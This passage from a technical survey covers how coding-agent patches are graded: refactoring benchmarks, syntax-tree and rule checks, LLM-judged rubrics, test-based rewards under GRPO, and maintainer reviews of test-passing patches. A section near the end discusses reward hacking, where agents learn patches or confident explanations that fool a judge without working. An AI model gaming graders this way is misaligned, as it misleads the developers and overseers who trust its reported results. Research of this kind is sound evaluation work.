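Tests are still necessary, because another 252 attempts completed the migration but broke something. However, passing every test was weak evidence that behaviour had stayed the same. For each of the 88 submissions that passed both the tests and the code comparison, six agents spent up to an hour each looking for a difference in behaviour from the original. They found one in 60 of the 88. One migrated web server sent an upload to the wrong part of the program when a request header contained an extra space. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) reviewed such benchmarks in *Test-Driven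 Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* and concluded that structural and behavioural checks can't replace each other.

*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in smaller tasks. A code smell is a sign of poor structure, such as duplicated code or a function that does too much. The researchers had an agent add smells to clean code from seven Python projects, and kept only the cases where the worsened code still passed its tests. The agents under evaluation then had to clean up the code.

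An agent that did nothing would therefore pass the tests in all 294 cases, barring unstable tests. None of the 12 combinations of model and agent software did that well. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen Code, passed in 94% of cases, but a language-model judge gave it only 50 points out of 100 for removing the smells, compared with 97 for the original clean code.

### Keeping to tests, with the new names in the specification

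One response is to use only refactorings that tests can detect. In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for commits that had "refactor" in the message and changed both test files and other files. They reduced 29,782 candidates to 170 tasks in seven languages. Experts rewrote every description, removed tests that required particular implementation details, and checked that the remaining tests pass only if an agent applies the refactoring correctly.

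Tests like these can detect a refactoring mainly when it changes how other code reaches something. One task replaces a central header file in NASA's flight software and touches 244 files. If an agent misses some of them, the program may no longer compile. Agents usually seem to fail this way. About 90% of the developers' patches change 20 files or fewer, while the same share of the agents' patches change no more than about ten. GPT-5.2 had the highest resolve rate of the six models Shi and colleagues tried, at 41.2%.

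The method has the same drawback as the interface lists in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent carries out a design that somebody else chose. Shi and colleagues want descriptions that leave no room for unintended solutions. Tests are also much better at finding a missed call than at finding leftover code, because a forgotten duplicate function still compiles and runs.

### Looking for names in the syntax tree

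A program can also inspect code without running it. Python can turn a source file into a syntax tree, a structured list of everything in the file, such as its function definitions, calls and imports. For the price calculation, a check could look like this:

```python
import ast

def functions(path):
    tree = ast.parse(open(path).read())
    return {n.name for n in ast.walk(tree)
            if isinstance(n, ast.FunctionDef)}

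assert "total_with_tax" in functions("pricing.py")
assert "invoice_total" not in functions("invoices.py")
assert "quote_total" not in functions("quotes.py")
```

The test fails on the empty and cosmetic patches, which have no `pricing.py`, and passes on the correct patch with the rename, so it is a fail-to-pass test for a refactoring. But it would reject the patch that kept the old names as one-line functions, and any patch that named the new function `add_tax`. It would also accept a `total_with_tax` that always returns zero, because the test never runs the code.

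RefactorBench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 refactoring tasks in nine Python projects, uses syntax-tree tests of this kind. In *RefactorPlatform*, Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues (2026) present software for running the benchmark. They count a task as passed if all its syntax-tree tests pass, and say that the pass rates therefore reflect changes that preserve behaviour. This isn't convincing for the Python tasks, because syntax-tree tests can't show whether a program still works.

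RefactorBench has three versions of each instruction, and scores vary a lot with the amount of detail. Without extra tools, qwen3.6-flash passed 71% of the tasks when the instruction explained what to change, where and how. It passed 59% when the instruction gave only the kind of refactoring and its target, and 44% when the request was vague. The best result with full instructions was 89%, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a code search tool. Vague requests make the task harder, but they may also leave out names or places that the tests check, and the scores don't separate these effects.

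Some results by type of refactoring raise the same question. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, ran GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1 on the vague version. The models passed 62% and 51% of the tasks, respectively, but neither passed any that involved splitting a class in two. A new class needs a name, so tests that require a particular name could explain these failures. The failures could equally reflect a real weakness in the models, which is how Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret them. GPT-5.2 also failed every task that involved bundling several parameters into a new object, but a smaller model passed 75% of those after extra training, so it is at least possible to pass those tests.

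The extra training came from RefactorForge, the same researchers' system for producing refactoring tasks in bulk. It has ordinary programming tools, not a language model, carry out a refactoring in a real project, and then generates syntax-tree tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The project's existing tests have to pass as well, so a function that always returns zero should normally be caught. The system produced 5,704 tasks:

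| Refactoring | What the syntax-tree tests check | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a function, class or constant | The new name has replaced the old one, including in calls and imports | 5,137 |
| Rename an attribute | The same, within the class and wherever other code uses it | 362 |
| Move a function | It is in the new file and not the old one, and imports point to the new file | 134 |
| Remove an unused import | The import is gone and the others remain | 46 |
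| Remove an unused function | The function is gone, and the remaining names match the reference solution | 25 |

Renames make up 96.4% of the tasks, and they suit this method because the instruction determines the result. If a user asks to rename `load` to `load_config`, it is fair to require that name. But a check can still be too strict. If an unused function were the only caller of a helper, an agent that deleted both would leave the code tidier but fail because the remaining names wouldn't match the reference solution.

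Ebrahimi and colleagues chose these refactorings because tools can perform and check them. They say their tasks don't involve judging whether a change improves the design. Removing the duplicated price calculation would not fit this set of tasks, because there are several good ways to do it.

### Rules for old and new code patterns

Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CODETASTE*, use more flexible checks on much larger refactorings. Their 100 tasks come from 87 projects in six languages, and the developers' patches change an average of 92 files. Each task has the project's test suite and about 81 rules. A rule is a pattern that a program searches for in the syntax tree, and there are two kinds:

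- A *reductive* rule describes an old pattern. It must match somewhere in the old code and nowhere in the developers' version.
- An *additive* rule describes a new pattern. It must match nowhere in the old code and somewhere in the developers' version.

This is the fail-to-pass idea applied to structure. On the old code, every old pattern is present and every new one is missing, so an empty patch satisfies no rules at all. The score for a task, which the researchers call alignment, is

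*alignment = (1 if the test suite shows no major regression, otherwise 0) × share of rules satisfied*

The score multiplies the two parts, so an agent earns nothing if it deletes the old code but breaks the program, or if it leaves the code unchanged.

One task replaces `useStoreSelector`, a JavaScript project's single general function for reading settings, with several specialised functions. The reductive rule matches any remaining calls to `useStoreSelector`. The additive rule matches a call to any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`, so `useSettingStore` and `useSystemStore` both pass. A unit test that imported one of these names would fail code that used the other. But an agent that chose `useSettings` would fail the additive rule, although that name is also acceptable.

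Thillen and colleagues had a language model write the rules from the task description and the old code, without showing it the developers' patch, so that the rules wouldn't be tied too closely to one solution. Another check removed rules that seemed to demand an arbitrary choice. A human expert agreed with 80% of its decisions in a small sample, so a fair number of arbitrary rules may remain. These would mostly be additive rules, because there are many ways to write the new code but nearly all of them remove the old pattern. Additive rules are only 22% of the total.

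The rules also leave a lot unchecked. Only 48.5% of the lines that the developers themselves changed match any rule.

In the benchmark's Instructed Track, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long on average:

| Model | Rules satisfied | Tasks with no major regression | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
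| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 32.1% |

All three models made most of the requested changes but differed mainly in how often they broke the program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often used search-and-replace commands across the whole project, whereas GPT-5.2 made its edits one by one. Newer models would presumably make more of the requested changes and break the program less often.

In the Open Track, the agent gets only a general area to improve, described in 38 characters on average. It has to work out what is wrong and how to fix it, under the same rules as before. GPT-5.2 had the highest alignment, at 7.9%. This rose to 15.1% when it wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the developers' solution picked the plan closest to it.

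These scores measure agreement with one team's decision, so they are a poor guide to how well the agents refactor. If the instruction were "Improve the pricing code", an agent might sensibly replace the unexplained number 1.2 with a named tax rate, but it would get no credit under rules about duplication. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that other refactorings are valid, but they also read some of the patches and found plenty of poor work. One agent fixed a typo in a class name and ignored the larger problem. Another added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of imports. The low scores are therefore partly deserved, but the rules can't be used to tell how much.

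### Criteria for the work left undone

Patterns are hard to write for a goal such as "the rest of the program now uses the shared version". *SWE Atlas*, from Scale AI, adds a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that software engineers wrote and a language model applies to the agent's patch. To succeed, a patch has to pass the tests and meet every criterion marked as essential. The 70 refactoring tasks average 18 tests and 17 criteria each.

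One task involves k6, a tool for testing how websites perform under heavy traffic. The user wants to move the code that collects data about requests and sends it to a server out of a larger package and into a separate one that other code can share. The specification lists eight names in the new package, such as `NewCollector` and `NewFlusher`, and the new tests call them.

An agent could copy the code into the new package, leave the old copy, and never make the main program call the new package. The new tests would pass because the new package works, and the rest of the program would behave as before. The rubric catches this because three criteria require the main program to call the new package and two require parts of the old code to be gone. Another criterion checks that a connection timeout is now 10 seconds, which the user also asked for and none of the listed tests seems to cover.

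Agents often left refactoring unfinished. Graded by tests alone, every model that *SWE Atlas* compared would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share that met the rubric was 15 to 40 percentage points lower. The best overall result in May 2026 was 48.6%, by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, though stronger models have come out since.

When agents left work undone, they had usually either completed only part of the main change, for example by removing only some of the duplicates, or left behind old functions, helpers and imports that were no longer needed. In another k6 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but kept the two methods it was meant to replace and their supporting variables, even though the instruction explicitly asked for one of those methods to be removed. Agents did best at moving code, solving 57% to 67% of those tasks. Breaking up large pieces of code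 was harder. The two newest models solved about half of those tasks, and older ones about a third.

Errors by the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could account for part of the gap between tests and rubric. The judge agreed closely with people on a sample of 200 decisions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but small errors add up over many criteria. The task about the shared package has 18 essential criteria, so a judge that wrongly failed one criterion in 50 would reject about 30% of perfect patches. Such errors can't easily explain a gap of 40 points, but they could explain much of a gap of 15.

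The judge also receives only the request, the patch and the criterion, not the rest of the project. A call that the agent overlooked doesn't appear in the patch, so the judge can detect the omission only if a criterion names that call, as the k6 criteria do.

Like rules and syntax-tree checks, a rubric can demand one particular design. *SWE Atlas* partly addresses this by stating the interface in the specification for 64% of its refactoring tasks. This makes criteria that mention `NewCollector` fair, but the agent no longer has to decide how to divide up the code. Three experts also reviewed the criteria for every task, and Scale AI dropped any that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The judge has instructions to treat names after "such as" as examples, so an agent that puts the code in `pkg/util/bufpool/` still meets a criterion that asks for a shared package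 "such as `pkg/writers/buffer/`".

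## Grading patches by rubric, and tests as a training reward

A company that wants to compare coding agents on its own projects may have no tests for a task, or no easy way to run them, and engineers are too expensive to write a rubric for every task, as they did for *SWE Atlas*. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, which the company Faros AI published in November 2026, an agent writes the rubric and a second language model applies it to patches without running any code. Because no tests call functions by name, a patch doesn't automatically fail for naming a function differently, but it can still lose points if a criterion mentions a particular name.

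### How an agent writes a rubric

The method builds on *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Scale AI used rubrics to pick the best of several patches. The Faros AI version works as follows:

1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It explores the code and writes yes-or-no criteria. It doesn't see the gold patch, but the patch's length sets the number of criteria, at about eight plus one for every 12 changed lines.
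2. The agent gives each criterion a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The criteria cover which files change, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it damages anything else, and how the code should behave when it runs.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights or the rest of the project. It marks each criterion as met or unmet.
4. A script computes the score:

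*score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria*

A rubric costs about 25 cents to write and half a cent to apply to a patch. The agent is instructed to write criteria that any correct solution could meet, so it should not require a particular function name or location unless the issue does.

The Django date field from the first section, where the test requires the string `"0-0-0"` for an extremely large year, shows how this works out. Thirteen of 15 agent systems instead returned what the user typed, as Django does for other invalid dates, and all of them failed. The rubric gives these results for one of their patches and for the gold patch:

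| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Agent's patch | Gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes no production file except `widgets.py` | 2 | Met | Met |
| Catches the error that an oversized year causes | 3 | Met | Met |
| Keeps the existing return value for both kinds of error | 2 | Met | Unmet |
| Returns that value for an oversized year instead of crashing | 3 | Met | Unmet |
| Five other criteria | 12 | Met | Met |

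The agent's patch scores 22/22, or 1.0, and the gold patch scores 17/22, or 0.77. The rubric corrects the test's wrong rejection of the agent's patch, but it makes the same kind of mistake with the gold patch. The issue asked for the crash to be fixed, but two criteria also require a particular return value, which the real developer didn't choose. This does less damage than a failed test would, because the gold patch loses only part of its score.

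### What agreement with the tests can prove

To validate the scores, the Faros AI researchers compared them with test results for 7,291 patches that the 15 systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Passing patches scored 0.84 on average and failing patches 0.51. Within a task, a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. On 35 of the 400 tasks that allowed this comparison, the rubric did no better than guessing.

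It's hard to say how good 82.6% is, because some of the tests are wrong. Suppose four patches pass a task's tests and four fail, but one of the failures is actually correct. A perfect grader gives all five correct patches the same top score. Of the 16 pairs of a passing and a failing patch, it orders 12 as the tests do and ties on four, so its agreement is 87.5% if ties count as half. A grader that copied the tests' mistake would reach 100%. Agreement well above 50% shows that the rubric detects real differences between patches, but beyond some point, more agreement could mean that it has the same faults as the tests.

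This is a real possibility because the researchers chose the agent's instructions using an automatic search that favoured instructions whose rubrics agreed with test results. Agreement was no lower on tasks outside the search, at 83.8%, so the instructions weren't merely fitted to particular tasks. They could still reflect patterns common to overspecified tests.

The comparison also needs at least one passing and one failing patch per task, so it excludes the 65 tasks that no system passed, including the Django date field task. A rubric could be most useful for tasks whose tests reject every reasonable solution, but the 82.6% figure doesn't cover them.

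Failing patches from better systems also got higher scores. The score gap between passing and failing patches was 0.48 for the weakest system and only 0.06 for the strongest. We'd expect this if the strongest system fails mainly because of unfair tests, which would fit Aggarwal and Hu's regrading. But the gap would also shrink if the judge overrated the tidier code of a better model. We can't tell from test results which explanation is right. The researchers suggest having people rank the patches for each task, which would be a much better check.

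They didn't make this comparison themselves, but they cite Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's verdicts agreed less well with human verdicts when the model used a generated rubric that developers hadn't revised.

### Mistakes by the rubric and the judge

Three other cases from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* show what can go wrong:

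- **A good catch, partly for bad reasons.** In a Django task, a table's default sort order was affecting how database queries grouped their results. An agent's patch fixed this but also changed the grouping when a programmer had asked for a sort order explicitly. The tests missed the new bug and a criterion caught it. The patch scored 0.08, but mostly because of other criteria. One required the variable that the gold patch uses, and the judge marked others as unmet although the patch arguably met them.
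- **Code that can't run.** A patch for the astronomy library Astropy contained a stray, wrongly indented line, so Python couldn't load the file. It scored 0.94. The line was visible in the patch, and any syntax checker would have found it.
- **Different scores for the same change.** Four systems submitted the same one-line change to a Django setting and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

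The last case seems to be unusually bad. When GPT-5.4 judged 400 patches five times each, its verdicts on a criterion differed only 4.8% of the time. Using a new rubric for the same task has a larger effect, changing a patch's score by 0.11 on average. Scores are therefore much easier to compare when they come from the same rubric.

### Why similarity to the gold patch fails

An older way to grade patches without running them is to compare their text with the gold patch. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used this method to train a model at Meta. A badly formatted answer earned −1, and any other answer earned a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the gold patch, measured by Python's `SequenceMatcher`. They didn't have to install any projects to compute this reward, so they could draw on a pool of about 11 million pull requests. The model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified,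 a record at the time for models of its size, though it generated 500 patches per task and used tests to help choose one.

The reward was useful, at least for bug fixes, but it can score wrong code above correct code, the same weakness that led researchers to abandon BLEU for code. If the gold patch for `incr_list` from the first section contains `[i + 1 for i in l]`, `SequenceMatcher` gives the wrong answer `[i - 1 for i in l]` a similarity of 0.94 and the correct answer `list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))` only 0.30. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring equivalent solutions. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero because real patches vary too much.

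Patches that pass the tests often differ from the gold patch, even for small fixes. In the Faros AI data, the median gold patch in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines, yet 62% of the passing patches contained fewer than half of the gold patch's added lines. Restructured code probably overlaps even less, since an agent can also put the same logic in another file or divide it into different functions.

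### Choosing one patch out of sixteen

Raghavendra and colleagues tested rubrics against several other ways of grading. Two models each wrote 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked one patch per task. The benchmark's own tests then decided whether the pick was right:

| How the patch was picked | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
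| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's overall verdict on each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Always a passing patch, if there was one | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric did best but was still about 11 points short of a perfect choice. Letting the agent explore the project also helped. With rubrics written from the issue alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points. A simple combination of the rubric and the agent's tests did better than either alone.

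Some patches passed the benchmark's tests but got low rubric scores. GPT-5 reviewed such cases in a sample of 100 tasks and classified 54% of the unmet criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the root of the problem or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as redundant, mistaken or too specific. GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics, so this wasn't an independent check.

Both rubric studies used SWE-bench Verified, which consists almost entirely of bug fixes. Their instructions also suit bug fixes, since they favour small, local edits and list mass renames among things a patch should avoid. This would be bad advice for a refactoring unless the agent writing the rubric noticed that the user had asked for a mass rename. The Faros AI researchers suspect that criteria about particular files would also be too restrictive for new features.

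### How a wrong rejection affects training

AI developers also use test results to train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. When a test rejects a correct patch during training, the model learns to write fewer patches like it, whereas the same error in a benchmark makes the agent's score slightly too low.

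A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at one task with each other. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes it, each attempt gets an advantage, given here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and five are correct, but the tests call a private helper function and three of the five use a different name for it. Only two attempts are rewarded, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. If all five correct attempts were rewarded, the average would be 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48.

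| Attempts | Reward from tests | Advantage | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, expected name | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 correct, another name | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

The training discourages the three correct attempts as much as the wrong ones. It also encourages the two with the expected name more than twice as strongly as it should, even though the name doesn't affect whether the code works.

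If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A test that no patch can pass therefore wastes computing time but does no other harm. Tests that reject only some of the correct patches do more harm.

### An experiment with fairer training tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such tests on training. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks similar to SWE-bench. Two models looked for requirements that the issue left open. For each one, a coding agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue, and the task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) were flawed. Unstated interfaces contributed to about a fifth of these flawed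 tasks.

They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 ordinary tasks, and another copy on 512 audited tasks of about the same difficulty. They did this three times for each set:

- The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.
- Replacing the tasks that the original model never solved, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. Of those tasks, 74% were flawed, but they almost never affected the training, for the reason given above.
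- Among tasks the model sometimes solved, 20% were flawed. These supplied about a fifth of the groups the model learned from, and the shortcut doesn't remove them.

This is good evidence that wrong rejections make training worse. It doesn't show how much of the harm comes from tests that required particular names, because the flawed tests also required exact messages, arbitrary design choices and behaviour nobody had asked for. The audit is also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts, and they agreed that neither the issue nor the project specified 33 of them.

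Other experiments suggest that wrong rejections do fairly little damage. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors to the rewards used to train a small model. Its average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when 10% of correct answers went unrewarded, and to 46.8 when 10% of wrong answers were rewarded. But random errors affect all correct answers equally, whereas a test that requires a specific helper name rejects the same patches every time. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of such systematic errors by Egashira and colleagues (2026), which found that wrong rejections mainly delay learning and wrong acceptances can make it collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, however, adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong acceptances made no detectable difference.

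Some builders of training tasks try to keep tests from rejecting correct patches by giving the agent more information. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, created 100,000 tasks and showed the tests to the model that wrote the specifications, so that it could mention any new function the tests call. Liu and colleagues rewrote the issues of 1,233 tasks whose tests required something the issues didn't state. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, let the agent read the tests because they were so strict that it would otherwise rarely pass. Giving away the design may be acceptable in training, but an agent that is always given the names of new functions gets little practice in choosing them.

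### Adding a model's score to the test result

Another approach is to keep the tests but give some credit to patches that fail them. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to read the full record of an agent's attempt, including the patch, and estimate the probability that it solved the issue. They then trained a coding agent with the combined reward

*reward = test score + estimated probability of success*

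where the test score is 1 if the patch passes, 0 if it fails and −0.5 if the agent never finishes. The agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. With only the model's estimates, it improved faster at first but did less well later.

This could help in the earlier example. Suppose the model gives each of the five correct attempts 0.9 and each of the three wrong ones 0.2. The rewards are then 1.9 for the two that pass the tests, 0.9 for the three correct ones that use another name, and 0.2 for the wrong ones. With the same normalisation as before, the advantage of the three renamed attempts rises from −0.58 to +0.02, so training no longer discourages them but hardly encourages them.

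This depends on the model scoring the renamed attempts as correct. If it gives them 0.3, their advantage is −0.51 and nearly all the benefit is lost. That could easily happen, because Shum and colleagues labelled the model's training examples with test results, so it may have learned the tests' mistakes. They removed tasks with no successful attempts, partly because unfair tests are often the reason every attempt fails. But the SWE-Gym audit found many flawed tests in tasks that a model sometimes solves, and SWE-Gym was one of their sources.

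A model can also be good at picking patches and bad at training agents. Shum and colleagues compared two models that were almost equally good at choosing the best of 32 attempts, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the models were used as rewards, one agent improved steadily and the other's training collapsed. The worse model often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones, which matters more in training because every attempt's score counts. So rubrics' success at choosing one patch out of 16 doesn't show that they would make a good reward, a question Raghavendra and colleagues left for later. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on running the code wherever this takes few resources, and checking that any substitute tracks success.

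### The case against rubrics

Grading by rubric avoids the dependence on names only if the judge's verdicts don't depend on them either. The Faros AI researchers cite Crupi and colleagues (2025), who found that even the best judge in their study changed some correct verdicts when they rewrote a function without changing what it does. Judges may also give higher scores to longer answers, or to answers from their own model family. In both rubric studies, a Claude model wrote the criteria and a GPT model applied them, but the judge can still favour patches from other GPT models.

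Criteria may also match the gold patch even if the agent that wrote them never saw it. In the Faros AI data, patches that passed the tests scored 0.87 on average if they resembled the gold patch and 0.78 if they didn't. The gap was largest for criteria about which files and functions to change. The agent may have read the project and expected the same solution as the developer, or its model may have remembered the real fix, which was public before the model's training. Some of the patches that resembled the gold patch may also have been better. But a rubric written for one design is unfair to patches that use another, just as a test is. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses such a rubric in its training reward, with criteria that can name the expected files, functions and kinds of edit.

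The most serious worry about training with rubrics is that agents will learn to write patches that score well with the judge but don't work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes reward hacking as a special case of wrong acceptance, in which the agent exploits a weakness in the grading. Tests have such weaknesses too, but a patch at least has to run to pass them. A judge that only reads the patch gave 0.94 to the Astropy patch that couldn't load, even though the agent wasn't trying to exploit the judge. If misleading comments or impressive but useless checks raised the score, GRPO would make them more common.

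The agent's own explanations could have the same effect. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their judge only the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can change the verdict. SWE-RM reads the agent's whole record, so an agent in training could earn a higher reward by sounding more confident.

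## What maintainers say about patches that pass the tests

Tests and rubrics are both substitutes for the judgment of the maintainers who decide which patches a project merges. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review agents' patches for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

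### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 296 patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other pull request. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an agent had written it. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge. METR made allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

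The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches without knowing that they were the original fixes. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR's averages for the five models allow a rough calculation of how the passing patches did:

| | Gold patches | Agents' patches that passed the tests |
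|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 68% | About 38% |
| At least 80% of the way to acceptance | About 85% | About 58% |

Dividing 38 by 68 gives 56%, which is why METR says that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment. The second row suggests that the maintainers' objections went beyond details, since about four in ten of the agents' passing patches needed more than finishing touches, compared with 15% of the gold patches.

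The adjustment is approximate. It would be exact if maintainers refused about a third of good patches by chance and never accepted a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. But they may also have recognised some of the gold patches, which would have inflated the 68% and made the adjusted scores too low.

On the adjusted scale, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. METR also used the results to estimate how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

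### Missed bugs and poor code

The maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example wordy or out of line with the project's standards. The first two reasons indicate that the tests wrongly accepted the patch. Tests of behaviour can't detect poor code, and a patch refused for that reason may still behave correctly, so the refused half is not the share of patches that behave wrongly.

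METR charts the reasons for rejection by model but doesn't give overall totals. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that functional errors caused "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many more of Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

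An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, lists every type of problem in each patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

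| Problem | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code | 50% | 64% |

Except in the first row, the patches that passed were hardly better than those that failed, though four patches are very few to judge by. The researchers estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. All four passing patches lacked tests. Maintainers in the later study were told to overlook missing tests, so the two acceptance rates aren't comparable.

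One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a string without splitting an emoji. The developer wrote a single function. The agent split the work between two functions and added checks that raise an error if any of the three arguments has the wrong type. None of the 26 test cases passes an argument of the wrong type, so the tests give the same result with or without the checks. Reviewers might disagree about whether the checks are careful or clutter.

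Newer models still add code that nobody requested. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) examined 6,728 test-passing patches from 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. An automatic measure flagged 3,753 pieces of code as unneeded, about a quarter of those it compared with the developers' patches. Of the flagged pieces, 43% were outside the functions that the developer had changed, and the rest added unrequested behaviour or pointless checks.

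### Turning review comments into tests

Tests often miss what a reviewer wants because nobody wrote it down before the patch arrived. He, Wang and colleagues (*SWE-Gate*, 2026) took such demands from real code reviews and wrote a separate test for each, for a benchmark of 303 tasks from 75 Python projects.

A contributor to Pydantic, a library for checking data, added a way to leave certain fields out of a program's output. The patch worked, but it changed a public data format that other programs might rely on. The reviewer suggested an optional parameter instead, and the contributor agreed. A functional test can check that the fields are gone, and a constraint test can check that the old format still works.

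Models may have seen the original pull requests in training, so the researchers moved each demand to a new setting. An agent looked for a suitable place in another project, introduced a bug there, and wrote both tests and two repairs. A task qualified only if the tests gave these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Not needed |
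| With the bug | Fails | Not needed |
| Repaired, but ignores the constraint | Passes | Fails |
| Repaired, and respects the constraint | Passes | Passes |

The third row, which has no equivalent in SWE-bench, confirms that the constraint test can reject a patch that fixes the bug. The last row confirms that a patch can satisfy both tests. People then inspected every task that passed the automatic checks.

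Four models attempted the tasks twice, once with the constraint in the specification and once without it:

| Model | Patches that passed the functional tests, constraint stated | Of these, broke the constraint | Share that broke it when the specification left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (30%) | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (36%) | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (36%) | 46% |
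| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (54%) | 79% |
| All four | 644 | 221 (34%) | 49% |

The 221 patches broke a requirement that the agents had been given, so unstated demands can't explain most of these failures. When the specification left the constraint out, some patches were presumably rejected wrongly, because a competent developer might not have known about it either. Stating the constraint raised the number of patches that passed both tests from 360 to 423, although fewer patches fixed the bug. The extra requirement may have made the tasks harder, but chance could also have contributed, because each model attempted each task only once.

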